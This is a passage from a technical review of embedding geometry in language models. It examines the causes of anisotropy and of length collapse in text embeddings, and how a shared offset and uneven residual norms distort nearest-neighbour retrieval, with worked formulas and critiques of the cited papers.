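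Experiments by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk support this explanation. They trained pairs of GPT-style models that were identical except that one used standard Adam and the other used Coupled Adam. Coupled Adam replaces the second moment of each token's embedding with the average over the vocabulary, so all tokens get the same step size and the updates again add up to zero. The shift in the table is the mean-norm ratio.

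| Parameters and training tokens | Shift with Adam | Shift with Coupled Adam | Test loss with Adam | Test loss with Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760 million, 20 billion | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 1.3 billion, 26 billion | 0.45 | 0.03 | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

Changing only the optimiser for the embeddings removed nearly all of the shift in the small models and most of it in the large ones. It also made cosine similarity between embeddings a better measure of meaning. In the smallest model in the table, its correlation with human ratings of word pairs rose from 0.05 to 0.57. A third version, which trained the embeddings by gradient descent with momentum, kept the shift to 0.02, as expected from the argument.

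The large models still had a small shift under Coupled Adam, and it grew with the amount of training. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect, but did not test, that weight tying causes this remaining shift. A tied table also receives gradients from its use as the input table, and those gradients need not add up to zero.

Other training settings affect how evenly a model's vectors spread. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger batches consistently raised effective rank, while reducing weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) substantially lowered it. Neither change reliably improved performance. Routine training choices can therefore give two models with the same architecture and data different geometries.

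Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the geometry of the embedding table only. The contrast between Qwen3's input table and its middle layers suggests that the layers add most of the offset in hidden states, and this explanation does not cover the part they add.

### Self-attention

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, looked for anisotropy where rare tokens could not easily explain it. They measured average cosine similarities in models that read characters or bytes instead of words and word fragments. All had high averages in at least one layer, and the models that also predict characters or bytes tended to have the highest. In three speech models, every layer averaged at least 0.2. Image transformers varied more. Most had clear anisotropy somewhere, but ViT had low averages throughout and MiT was close to isotropic.

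For comparison, Godey and colleagues tested image models based on convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring pixels with fixed learned weights. Nearly all were isotropic. Batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean, could explain this in some of them, but ConvNeXt was isotropic without it. The comparison doesn't fully separate convolution from attention, because one of the isotropic models, CvT, is a transformer with convolutions added. CvT and MiT show that a model can use attention without having a high average cosine.

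The way attention computes its weights could favour anisotropy. For each token $i$, the layer multiplies the hidden state by learned matrices to get a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on $q_i\cdot k_j$. In trained models, attention is often sharp, meaning that a few tokens get nearly all the weight.

To see how an offset changes this, split each query and key into its mean and its deviation from the mean, $q_i=\bar q+q_i'$ and $k_j=\bar k+k_j'$. Then

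$$q_i\cdot k_j=\bar q\cdot\bar k+q_i'\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot k_j'+q_i'\cdot k_j'.$$

The first two terms are the same for every $j$, so they cancel in the softmax that converts scores to weights. The third term, $\bar q\cdot k_j'$, varies with $j$, and a large mean query magnifies the differences between keys' scores. For two keys, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while scores of 5 and 0 give 0.993 and 0.007. Since $\bar q$ is the same for all tokens, their attention concentrates on the same few keys. A model can get a large mean query by having hidden states with a large mean.

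Godey and colleagues tested this on a single untrained transformer block, with weights randomly initialized as in BERT. They fed it 16 sequences of 512 random token embeddings and added the same vector to every embedding. Small offsets had little effect, but as the vector grew, the attention scores moved further from zero and attention became sharper. At every offset size, the block's outputs also had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than its inputs, an increase that could accumulate across the many blocks of a full model.

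They then followed queries and keys through the training of a BERT model. In most attention heads (the parallel units within a layer), the mean query and mean key drifted until they pointed in the same or opposite directions. The magnitude of their dot product grew as attention became sharper. Godey and colleagues think the larger products make sharper attention possible, but $\bar q\cdot\bar k$ is one of the terms that cancel. Its growth can accompany sharper attention only if the keys also vary along the direction of the mean query. BERT's queries and keys also have learned biases, so their means can drift even when the mean hidden state does not.

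The paper reports these findings as correlations and does not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy. The causation could also run the other way, with training favouring sharp attention and sharp attention producing the offset.

The paper also concludes that anisotropy does not always come from a shift of the mean, but its test of this is weak. For several models, including HuBERT and one version of Whisper, a layer's average cosine did not correlate with the norm of its mean hidden state. But that norm also depends on the length of the layer's vectors. Once the vectors are rescaled to norm one, a high average cosine always implies a shared direction.

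### The isotropic Pythia models

In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the large models in Pythia, a family of openly released GPT-style models, have embeddings spread around the origin. These models use self-attention and learn to predict the next token from ordinary text, which contains many rare tokens. These features together therefore do not guarantee anisotropy, although any of them may still contribute to it when other conditions hold.

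Machina and Mercer trace the isotropy to the final layer normalisation, which training optimises for isotropy in the large Pythia models. If the learned bias exactly cancels the mean that the hidden states would otherwise have, the final hidden states have mean zero, and $c$ in the earlier equation is zero too. Gao and colleagues dismissed this case because ordinary training was unlikely to reach exactly zero, but coming close is enough in practice because the shared push then becomes very weak.

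According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer attribute the better isotropy of the large Pythia models to the absence of weight tying. Untying keeps the output gradients away from the input embedding table, but the output table still receives them. Untying also can't be a sufficient cause, because the smaller Pythia models have separate tables too.

Despite this result, vectors from a middle layer of a large Pythia model may form an elongated cloud. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) measured the leading share of variance in hidden states from Wikipedia text, using all layers of Pythia-2.8B and BLOOM-3B at several stages of training. In both models, this share grew during training and then levelled off. The measure ignores any offset from the origin, so it can grow even when the embeddings are spread around the origin.

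### How the geometry develops during training

In the GPT-style models that Razzhigaev and colleagues examined, the leading share was highest in the middle layers and lower toward the first and last layers. In BERT-style encoders, it was more even across layers. Holmström and colleagues found that average cosine rises and falls in a similar way, so in many generative models both offset and elongation are strongest in the middle layers.

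Razzhigaev and colleagues also estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the vectors vary locally. Their method uses only the distances from each vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a line and 1.07 in ten dimensions. Averaged over layers, intrinsic dimension rose sharply early in training and later fell. During the early rise, the cloud of vectors as a whole was stretching along one direction while neighbourhoods within it were gaining dimensions. A single measure of anisotropy would not show this local change, which is closer to what a nearest-neighbour search uses.

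*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason for the stretching. It treats embeddings as points near a curved surface. A small patch of a curved surface is almost flat, so points sampled from it vary mostly along the flat directions, called tangent directions. On a circle of radius 1, a point 0.1 along the curve is 0.1 away in the tangent direction but only 0.005 off the tangent line. At a distance of 1 along the curve, the figures are 0.84 and 0.46. If training keeps frequent tokens within small neighbourhoods, the embeddings will vary far more along the tangent directions than along any others.

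To check the premise, Bernas and colleagues measured how far each token's embedding moved around its average between saved copies of a model, leaving out the start of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In EuroBERT, a multilingual masked language model, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller version and 0.1 for the larger. But how far a token's embedding moves between training steps may be a poor guide to how its hidden states vary between contexts. Adam's larger steps for rare tokens could also produce the same correlation without a curved surface.

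In their main experiment, Bernas and colleagues estimated tangent directions from the model's activations during training. In both BERT-style and GPT-style models, these directions captured an unusually large part of the gradient, and more of its anisotropy than an equal number of comparison directions. Training therefore seems to reinforce the directions along which the vectors already vary. However, part of the alignment between the gradient and these directions may follow from the algebra alone, since the gradient for an output embedding is a multiple of a hidden state.

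### Anisotropy outside transformers

Mamba is a language model without attention. It reads a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size state:

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the input at position $t$, $A_t$ controls how much of the old state survives and $B_t$ how the new input enters. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, compared the raw states of a 130-million-parameter Mamba after it had read different sentences. The average cosine was 0.9999. For sentences about a cat and about quantum entanglement, the first few coordinates agreed to about three decimal places.

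They suggest that the old state decays slowly while $B_t$ sends all inputs in roughly the same direction, so that after many steps the state reflects the model's weights more than the text. They did not isolate this mechanism in an experiment. A high cosine similarity also does not mean that the content is gone. A classifier trained on the raw states reached 79 percent accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, which would be impossible if the states were constant. Another failed at judging whether sentences were grammatical, giving all 1,043 test sentences the same label.

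The results for Mamba's ordinary outputs, which pass through further learned layers, are less clear. When averaged over each sentence's tokens, these outputs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.453 on ten unrelated sentences and 0.9966 on 1,500 pairs from a similarity benchmark. Related pairs in the benchmark could explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it. The lower figure is poor evidence that averaging the outputs avoids anisotropy. RoBERTa, a transformer, scored 0.984 on the same benchmark pairs.

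Other models besides Mamba show the same pattern. Gao and colleagues saw similar clustering of word embeddings in a translation model built on an LSTM, an older recurrent network, and average cosine similarity also rose with depth in ELMo. Attention may encourage anisotropy, but a model can develop it without attention.

### Which explanations are compatible

The rare-token and optimiser explanations fit together because both start from the same gradient, which pushes most token embeddings away from the current hidden state. Adam's unequal step sizes keep those pushes from cancelling out. This explains the shift in the output embedding table well, and in a tied model the first layer receives the same shifted vectors. Attention can then preserve or enlarge the shift through the layers, and a final layer normalisation can remove it, as in the large Pythia models. The tangent-direction explanation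 is also compatible, because it explains an elongated spread rather than a shift.

Rare words cannot be the only cause of anisotropy, because byte-level and speech models are anisotropic too. Models with attention can also avoid anisotropy, as MiT and the large Pythia models do.

The evidence is strongest for the optimiser, because the shift nearly disappeared when Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk changed it. The evidence for hidden states consists of correlations, observations during training and a test on an untrained block. A comparable experiment would be to train matched models with and without sharp attention and compare their hidden states layer by layer.

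## Why embeddings of longer texts lie closer together

Length collapse is the tendency of longer texts to have more similar embeddings than shorter texts. It occurs partly because the average of many token vectors lies closer to their shared mean than the average of a few. Attention can strengthen the effect, and training can weaken or even reverse it.

### Averaging tokens

Suppose every token vector is a shared mean plus independent noise, $h_i=\mu+\varepsilon_i$. The noise has mean zero and expected squared norm $s^2$. A plain average over $L$ tokens leaves $\mu$ unchanged, but the noise partly cancels, and its expected squared norm falls to $s^2/L$. With $r=s^2/\|\mu\|^2$, the text's vector has expected squared norm

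$$\|\mu\|^2+\frac{s^2}{L}=\|\mu\|^2\left(1+\frac rL\right).$$

The noise in one text is independent of the noise in another, so the expected dot product of two text vectors is $\|\mu\|^2$, whatever their lengths. Dividing it by the two norms gives the approximate expected cosine for texts of $L$ and $M$ tokens:

$$\cos\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac rL\right)\left(1+\frac rM\right)}}.$$

With $r=20$, two single tokens have an average cosine of 1/21, or about 0.05, so the token vectors look nearly isotropic. The average is 0.33 for two 10-token texts, 0.57 for a 10-token and a 1,000-token text, and 0.98 for two 1,000-token texts. A short query is therefore closer, on average, to long texts than to other short ones. Because the formula multiplies one factor for each text, it ranks unrelated candidates by length alone, longest first, whatever the length of the query.

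The size of the effect depends on $r$:

| $r$ | Two single tokens | Two 10-token texts | Two 1,000-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The top row resembles the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, where random tokens had an average cosine of 0.99. Cosines in this row are already so high for short texts that they can barely rise with length. Even a tiny rise can reorder neighbours, because a large shared mean also shrinks the differences in cosine due to content. In the bottom row, the shared mean is too weak to raise cosines much, even at 1,000 tokens.

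Texts also have topics, and a topic does not average out. Add to every token of a text the same topic vector $t$, which differs from text to text, averages zero over all texts and has expected squared norm $q\|\mu\|^2$. The expected cosine of two texts on the same topic is then

$$\frac{1+q}{\sqrt{\left(1+q+\frac rL\right)\left(1+q+\frac rM\right)}},$$

and for unrelated topics the numerator is 1. With $r=20$ and $q=0.4$:

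| Lengths | Unrelated topics | Same topic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 10 and 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The cosine between unrelated long texts now levels off well below 1, but a 10-token query is still closer to an unrelated long text (0.46) than to a short text on its own topic (0.41). Some of the rise with length is legitimate, because a longer text gives a clearer estimate of its topic. Even with no shared mean, the cosine between two texts on the same topic would rise from 0.17 at 10 tokens to 0.95 at 1,000.

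Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the formula without the topic term and check it on random vectors, without a language model. They drew 200 pairs of sequences of 4,096-dimensional vectors, with $r \approx 41$. One sequence in each pair had 100 vectors and the other had between 100 and 333. The formula gives a cosine of 0.71 when both sequences have 100 vectors and 0.79 when the second has 333, and the measured cosines changed with length as predicted.

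Mitra and Kumar's tests on real models are harder to interpret. They compared solutions to 164 programming problems in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and measured how much closer the Python solutions were to those in the other languages than the others were to each other. The ratio of the shorter to the longer token count explained 52 to 75 percent of the variance in this measure across four code models. For translated sentences in Mistral-7B, the ratio explained 23 percent of the variance in cosine between English and French and 33 percent between English and German. However, their formula depends on the lengths themselves, not only on their ratio. Two 10-token texts and two 1,000-token texts both have a ratio of 1, but the formula predicts very different cosines for them. A translation much longer or shorter than the original may also be a looser translation. Mitra and Kumar also suggest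 that Python looks close to other languages because its token sequences are short, but their formula predicts lower cosines for shorter sequences.

The formula leaves out several features of real texts. Words in a text repeat and depend on each other, so 1,000 real tokens cancel less noise than 1,000 independent ones would. The noise may also lie mostly along a few directions, which doesn't change the average cosine much but makes it vary more from pair to pair, especially between short texts. For two 10-token texts with $r=20$, chance alignment of their noise adds a standard deviation of 0.02 to the cosine if the noise fills 768 dimensions evenly, and 0.21 if its participation ratio is 10. In the second case, some unrelated short texts will be closer to a short query than most long texts are, even though long texts are closer on average.

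Most importantly, an encoder computes each token's vector using the rest of the text, so $\mu$ and $r$ can change with length. Encoders that use the first or last token's vector don't average token vectors at the end, but their layers still mix tokens because attention takes weighted averages.

### Attention as a low-pass filter

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, coined the term "length collapse" and argue that this mixing inside the layers is its main cause. They began by using embeddings to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and found that accuracy fell with review length in all five encoders they tried. The columns give the length in tokens, and the entries are accuracies in percent.

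| Encoder | Under 100 | 100–199 | 200–299 | 300–399 | 400–499 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 59.8 | 56.9 | 55.3 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| GIST | 62.2 | 60.9 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| E5 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 63.4 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
| BGE | 75.6 | 69.7 | 64.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| GTR | 75.8 | 71.0 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 66.5 |

BGE's embeddings of medical documents also had higher average cosines in the longer groups, although long reviews may be harder to classify for other reasons, such as mixing praise with criticism. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in three encoders built on large generative models. On each of three collections of long texts, all three encoders produced a higher average cosine for texts of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens than for those under 1,000. For NV-Embed-v2 on one collection, the average rose from 0.32 to 0.59.

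Their explanation splits each token's vector into the average of all token vectors in the text and the token's deviation from that average. In signal-processing terms, the average is the zero-frequency component and the deviations are the higher frequencies. A low-pass filter keeps the average and weakens the deviations.

An attention layer multiplies the matrix of token vectors, $X$, by an $n\times n$ matrix $A$ of attention weights and by a learned matrix $W_V$. All entries of $A$ are positive and each row sums to 1, so every new token vector is a weighted average of the old ones. Repeating this averaging many times leads to rank collapse. For a single layer, with $D(\cdot)$ for the deviations from the average over tokens,

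$$\|D(AXW_V)\|_F\le\sigma_a\,\|W_V\|_2\,\|D(X)\|_F .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, $\|W_V\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $W_V$ can stretch a vector, and $\sigma_a$ is the corresponding factor for $D(A)$. A smaller $\sigma_a$ means stronger filtering.

To link $\sigma_a$ to length, Zhou and colleagues assume that the entries of the queries and keys follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, and that the attention scores are independent with variance $\sigma_s^2$. They then derive the bound

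$$\sigma_a\le\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\sqrt{1+e^{-2\sigma_s^2}}\,(n-1)^{3/2}+1}}.$$

With $\sigma_s=1$, this is 0.41 for 10 tokens, 0.22 for 100 and 0.12 for 1,000.

The proof contains an error. It shows that $\sigma_a$ is at most $\|A\|_F$, then derives the expression above as a value for $\|A\|_F$. But each row of $A$ sums to 1, so the squares in a row add up to at least $1/n$, and those in all $n$ rows to at least 1. $\|A\|_F$ is therefore at least 1. The mistake comes from dropping a "+1" in an approximation for sums of log-normal variables. The "+1" can be safely dropped only when the scores vary enormously relative to the number of tokens.

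The conclusion can still hold under the same assumptions. If the scores are independent, each entry of $A$ is near $1/n$, with random fluctuations whose size is also proportional to $1/n$. The largest stretch factor of a random $n\times n$ matrix is proportional to $\sqrt n$ times the size of its entries, so $\sigma_a$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. For attention with random weights, *Mind the Gap* (2024) also finds a form of rank collapse that comes from context length rather than network depth.

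Trained attention is far from random, so measurements matter more here than the theorem. In the last layer, $\sigma_a$ fell with text length in four of the five encoders and rose in the fifth, E5. Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise to unusual attention patterns in E5's deep layers. E5 still lost almost ten points of accuracy between the shortest and longest reviews, so stronger filtering in the last layer can't be the explanation for every encoder.

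The filter also makes the tokens within one text more alike, whereas length collapse makes the embeddings of different texts more alike, so the first doesn't by itself explain the second. If an encoder averages its tokens, filtering out their deviations from the average in the final layer doesn't change the text's embedding, because those deviations cancel anyway. To get from similar tokens to similar texts, Zhou and colleagues assume that the average word vector is roughly the same in every text.

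That assumption is close to the averaging explanation, as their own test of it shows. They averaged the fixed input vectors from BGE's embedding table over each text and compared the results. In three collections of medical and scientific texts, the average cosine rose with text length, within a range of roughly 0.91 to 0.96. The test doesn't involve attention, so averaging alone can produce a rise.

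They still consider attention the main cause, and support this with texts that repeat a single word. One text repeated "dog" up to 200 times, and the other repeated "cat" the same number of times. The average of a repeated fixed vector is the same at any length, yet the cosine between the two texts' embeddings rose with the number of repetitions, so something besides averaging must contribute. It could be attention, but the two texts also share position vectors and special markers, and such texts are unlike anything in ordinary training data.

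### Sharpening attention with TempScale

If attention averages too broadly in long texts, sharper attention should help. TempScale, the remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose, divides the attention scores by a temperature $\tau$ below 1 before the softmax:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\tau\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys. At $\tau=0.5$, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12 instead of 0.73 and 0.27. The method needs no retraining, and the same temperature applies in every layer.

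The average relative gain was 0.94 percent over 43 datasets from two embedding benchmarks, MTEB and LongEmbed, and 1.10 percent on the four LongEmbed datasets, which test the retrieval of long documents. BGE's average score rose from 50.28 to 50.63. E5 improved most, from 48.83 to 49.55. For each encoder, Zhou and colleagues chose the best of seven temperatures by its performance on one task. The choices included 1.0, which changes nothing, so this selection favours small positive results.

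The pattern of gains only partly fits the explanation. Sentence-similarity tasks, where most texts are short, improved by just 0.14 percent, as expected. But clustering improved by 1.47 percent, more than the retrieval of very long documents, even though several of the clustering datasets consist of titles. The ranks of long documents in search results are better evidence. In SciFact, a collection of scientific papers, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved E5's longest relevant documents from an average rank of 67 to 39. The average for ANCE hardly changed, from 81 to 82.

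Zhou and colleagues also tried sharpening attention more in longer texts by multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$. This lowered BGE's average score from 52.7 to 23.7. For 500 tokens the multiplier is about 6, which makes the encoder's attention very different from what it was in training, so the failure is weak evidence about milder adjustments for length.

### Length or varied content

In the averaging model, lengthening a text reduces the noise only if the added text brings new content rather than repetition. This distinction is central to the explanation in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the effect to pooling over varied content and not to length itself.

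Their first theorem concerns a text of $k$ sentences with unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$. Let $C_{\text{pair}}$ be the average cosine distance between the sentences, and $C_{\text{mean}}$ the average distance from each sentence to their pooled vector. Then

$$C_{\text{mean}}=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}.$$

The more a text's sentences vary, the less its pooled vector resembles them. This follows from the link between average cosine and the norm of the mean, since $C_{\text{mean}}$ is one minus that norm. For ten sentences with an average distance of 0.1 between them, the pooled vector is on average 0.05 from each sentence. If the average distance between sentences is 0.5, the pooled vector is on average 0.26 from each.

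Real encoders don't average separately computed sentence vectors, so Gao, Xu and colleagues tested the relation on whole texts. They joined ten sentences into one text, choosing either adjacent sentences, sentences from the same document, or sentences from anywhere in the corpus, and encoded the result as a single input. In all 25 combinations of five encoders and five corpora, the rank correlation between the two distances was at least 0.82.

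The second theorem is about distances between different texts. Take $n$ unit vectors with average cosine $S$, and average each one with $k$ others drawn at random from the set. The expected distance between the new vectors is smaller than before, and it shrinks further as $k$ grows. If distance means one minus the dot product, the reduction is

$$(1-\alpha^2)\,\frac{1-S}{n},\qquad \alpha=\frac{n-1-k}{(k+1)(n-1)}.$$

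The factor $1/n$ makes this reduction tiny. For 10,000 vectors with an average cosine of 0.5, it cannot exceed 0.00005. Averaging therefore barely changes the expected dot product, just as it left $\|\mu\|^2$ unchanged in the token model. But averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector, and cosine divides by the norms, so the cosine rises. In a large collection, shrinking norms cause practically all of the collapse in cosine distance, although Gao, Xu and colleagues describe them as accelerating it.

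With the norms included, the result is the earlier formula with sentences in place of tokens. For large $n$, the average of $k+1$ randomly chosen unit vectors has expected squared norm $S+(1-S)/(k+1)$. The expected cosine between two such averages is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{r}{k+1}},\qquad r=\frac{1-S}{S}.$$

If $S$ is 0.5, pooling ten random sentences raises the average cosine to 0.91.

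The experiments are more informative than the second theorem because they vary length and content separately. Gao, Xu and colleagues split a corpus into sentences and extended each sentence to a text of two, five or ten sentences by repeating it, adding the sentences that followed it, or adding random sentences from the corpus. On scientific abstracts encoded with bge-large, repetition slowly reduced the average distance between embeddings. Adding the following sentences reduced it faster, and adding random sentences reduced it about three times as much as repetition did. The three methods ranked in the same order with two other encoders, e5-large and all-mpnet, on both the abstracts and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

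Varied content therefore has a larger effect than length alone. But repetition also brought the embeddings somewhat closer together, which averaging fixed vectors can't explain. The attention mechanism or a mismatch with the text lengths used in training could explain this remaining effect.

Gao, Xu and colleagues summarise variation within a text as semantic shift, the sum of the distances between consecutive sentences multiplied by the average distance between all pairs. Semantic shift is zero for a repeated sentence, and it was larger where the embeddings collapsed more. However, it also depends on length. If all sentences are 0.5 apart, a text of two sentences has a shift of 0.25 and a text of ten has a shift of 2.25, because the sum has more terms. The comparison with repetition is therefore better evidence for the role of content than the correlation between semantic shift and collapse.

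They also tested whether the collapse damages search. They used 1,000 sentences as queries and checked whether each query's nearest neighbour in the original corpus was still nearest after lengthening. With repetition, this was true for 98 to 100 percent of queries. On the abstracts with bge-large, the figures for the other two methods were:

| Sentences per text | Following sentences added | Random sentences added |
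|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.72 | about 0.72 |
| 10 | about 0.42 | about 0.57 |

Gao, Xu and colleagues conclude that random mixing does the most damage, but in this case adding the sentences that follow in the passage did more. The test also overstates the damage in both columns, because in the ten-sentence versions each query sentence appears in about nine texts besides its own, and retrieving any of those counts as an error. When the added sentences come from the same passage, these texts are also similar in topic to the query, which could explain the lower figure.

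### How training and scoring change the direction

Repeating a text makes it longer without adding meaning, so it tests how the encoder itself responds to length. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained MiniLM, a small encoder, for similarity on pairs of duplicate questions with an average of 14 tokens. When they then repeated each text 100 times, the cosine between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Cosines also generally rose across a standard set of sentence pairs, but they fell in the same encoder without the similarity training.

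Xiao and colleagues partly explain this by noting that when a text is repeated, the special marker at its start is not, so the marker gets a smaller share of attention and the words get a larger one. In their equations, every word gains in proportion to the attention it already had, so the words' relative weights within a layer stay the same, although the paper emphasises that the most influential words gain most. This shift in attention happens with or without similarity training, so it can't by itself explain why the two versions moved in opposite directions. Xiao and colleagues attribute that difference to the last few layers, where similarity training makes the tokens of a text more alike.

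Their measurements also suggest that anisotropy depends on the text lengths an encoder was trained on. The trained MiniLM's embeddings were close to isotropic for texts of the length used in training, but repeating the texts to make them longer made the embeddings anisotropic. An encoder trained only on short questions may therefore have a low average cosine similarity on a short-text benchmark and a high one on documents.

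In search, encoders can favour short texts over long ones. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) tested encoders trained to match questions with passages. For each of 250 questions, it compared a single sentence containing the answer with a document that began with the same sentence and continued with unrelated material. The sentence alone scored significantly higher, both for encoders with first-token pooling and for Contriever, which averages its token vectors. In a separate analysis, scores fell with document length but rose with how often a document named the subject of the question.

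This doesn't contradict the averaging model, because the question and the answer sentence are related, and the extra material weakens the match. The scores are also dot products, so they depend on the norms, which cosine divides out. In the earlier example with $r=20$ and $q=0.4$, suppose a 10-token query has two candidates, a 10-token sentence on the same topic and a 100-token document that contains one such sentence and nine on other topics.

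| Score | Sentence alone | Sentence in a longer document |
|---|---|---|
| Expected dot product, in units of $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| Expected cosine | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The short candidate scores higher with the dot product and the long one scores higher with cosine, although the vectors are the same. Xiao and colleagues cite a finding by Thakur and colleagues that retrievers trained with dot products and with cosine had opposite length biases. That finding fits the example, although it concerns training as well as scoring.

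Some retrievers keep a separate vector for every token instead of pooling, and compare a query with a document token by token. This gives a long document more chances of a good match. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (2026) compares one such model, jina-embeddings-v4, with Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which produces one vector per text. The wrong documents that the Jina model retrieved were much longer than the relevant ones, while Qwen's were closer in length. The two models also differ in their training, so pooling may not explain the whole difference, but the Jina results show that a preference for long texts can arise without pooling.

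Other encoders seem to respond only weakly to length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same online comments to different lengths. Longer versions were more similar to one another in DeBERTa and BGE, but similarity barely changed with length in all-mpnet-base. BGE and all-mpnet-base both have similarity training, so such training alone doesn't remove the effect.

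*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) also reports no material effect of length for its encoder, but on weaker evidence. It correlated each of 368 coordinates with the length of 4,410 texts relative to their originals. The correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the paper concludes that none was strong enough to change cosine similarity much. But with that many independent texts, chance alone would give a standard deviation of only 0.015. Many modest correlations can add up, so length could still affect cosine similarity even though no single coordinate correlates strongly with it.

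## How uneven density distorts nearest neighbours

Anisotropy can raise the cosines between unrelated texts without changing which texts are nearest neighbours. The neighbours change only when the cosines rise more for some candidates than for others, for example because those candidates lie closer to the common direction.

### Compression and distortion

Under compression, an encoder turns each pair's similarity in content, $s$, into a measured similarity $g(s)$, where $g$ is an increasing function that is the same for all pairs. This preserves the order of neighbours and affects only fixed cut-offs. For example, if $g(s)=0.9+0.1s$, candidates with content similarities of 0.2 and 0.6 have measured similarities of 0.92 and 0.96, so the second is still nearer. But a threshold of 0.95 accepts every pair whose content similarity is at least 0.5.

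Neighbour lists stay the same even if a different increasing function is applied to each query's scores, because each list compares candidates for only one query. A targeted selection that takes the top candidate for each target in turn is therefore unaffected, but one that pools the scores of all targets is affected. If the function depends on the candidate, it can distort a list by changing the order of its candidates.

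Tacheny found that six popular encoders differ mostly in how much they compress their cosines. Among pairs with a cosine near 0.8, the average human rating was 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. Tacheny then used 5,749 rated pairs to fit an increasing function for each encoder that converts its cosines to the human scale. Among new pairs with a converted score of at least 0.8, 79 to 86 percent also had a human rating that high, compared with 29 to 73 percent of pairs with a raw cosine of at least 0.8.

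Such functions don't change any neighbour list, so they can't repair disagreements about order. The encoders Tacheny compared disagreed about which of two sentence pairs ranked higher in 8.0 to 14.8 percent of cases, depending on which two encoders were compared. Length could do little to distort the order in this test, since only 15 of the 2,758 texts had more than one sentence.

Whether an offset compresses or distorts depends on the residuals. Suppose every embedding is the corpus mean, with norm $c$, plus a residual perpendicular to it. Let $\rho_q$ and $\rho$ be the norms of the query's and the candidate's residuals, and $\theta$ the angle between the residuals. Then

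$$\cos(q,x)=\frac{c^2+\rho_q\,\rho\cos\theta}{\sqrt{c^2+\rho_q^2}\,\sqrt{c^2+\rho^2}}.$$

If all residuals have the same norm, this is an increasing function of $\cos\theta$, so the offset compresses the similarities without changing their order. If the norms differ, a candidate's rank also depends on its $\rho$.

For example, let the mean be (10, 0, 0) and the query (10, 1, 0). Item A is relevant because its residual has a large component in the direction of the query's residual. Item B is generic and lies almost at the mean.

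| | A: (10, 3, 3) | B: (10, 0, 0.2) | Nearer item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.943 | 0.995 | B |
| Euclidean distance, before or after centring | 3.61 | 1.02 | B |
| Cosine after centring and renormalisation | 0.71 | 0 | A |
| Euclidean distance after centring and renormalisation | 0.77 | 1.41 | A |

Centring moves all points by the same amount, so Euclidean distances don't change. The order reverses only after renormalisation, which removes the difference in residual norm between A (4.24) and B (0.2).

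When the residuals are small compared with the mean, the cosine is approximately

$$\cos(q,x)\approx 1-\frac{\rho_q^2+\rho^2-2\rho_q\,\rho\cos\theta}{2c^2}.$$

The numerator is the squared Euclidean distance between the two residuals. Its $\rho^2$ term lowers a candidate's score whatever the query is. A candidate at the mean has $\rho=0$, and a related candidate scores lower than it whenever $\rho>2\rho_q\cos\theta$. A meets this condition, since its $\rho$ is 4.24 and $2\rho_q\cos\theta$ is 1.41. If A's residual were a quarter as long, A would be at (10, 0.75, 0.75) and score 0.997, higher than B. The condition is also easier to meet when $\rho_q$ is small, so generic queries tend to retrieve generic texts.

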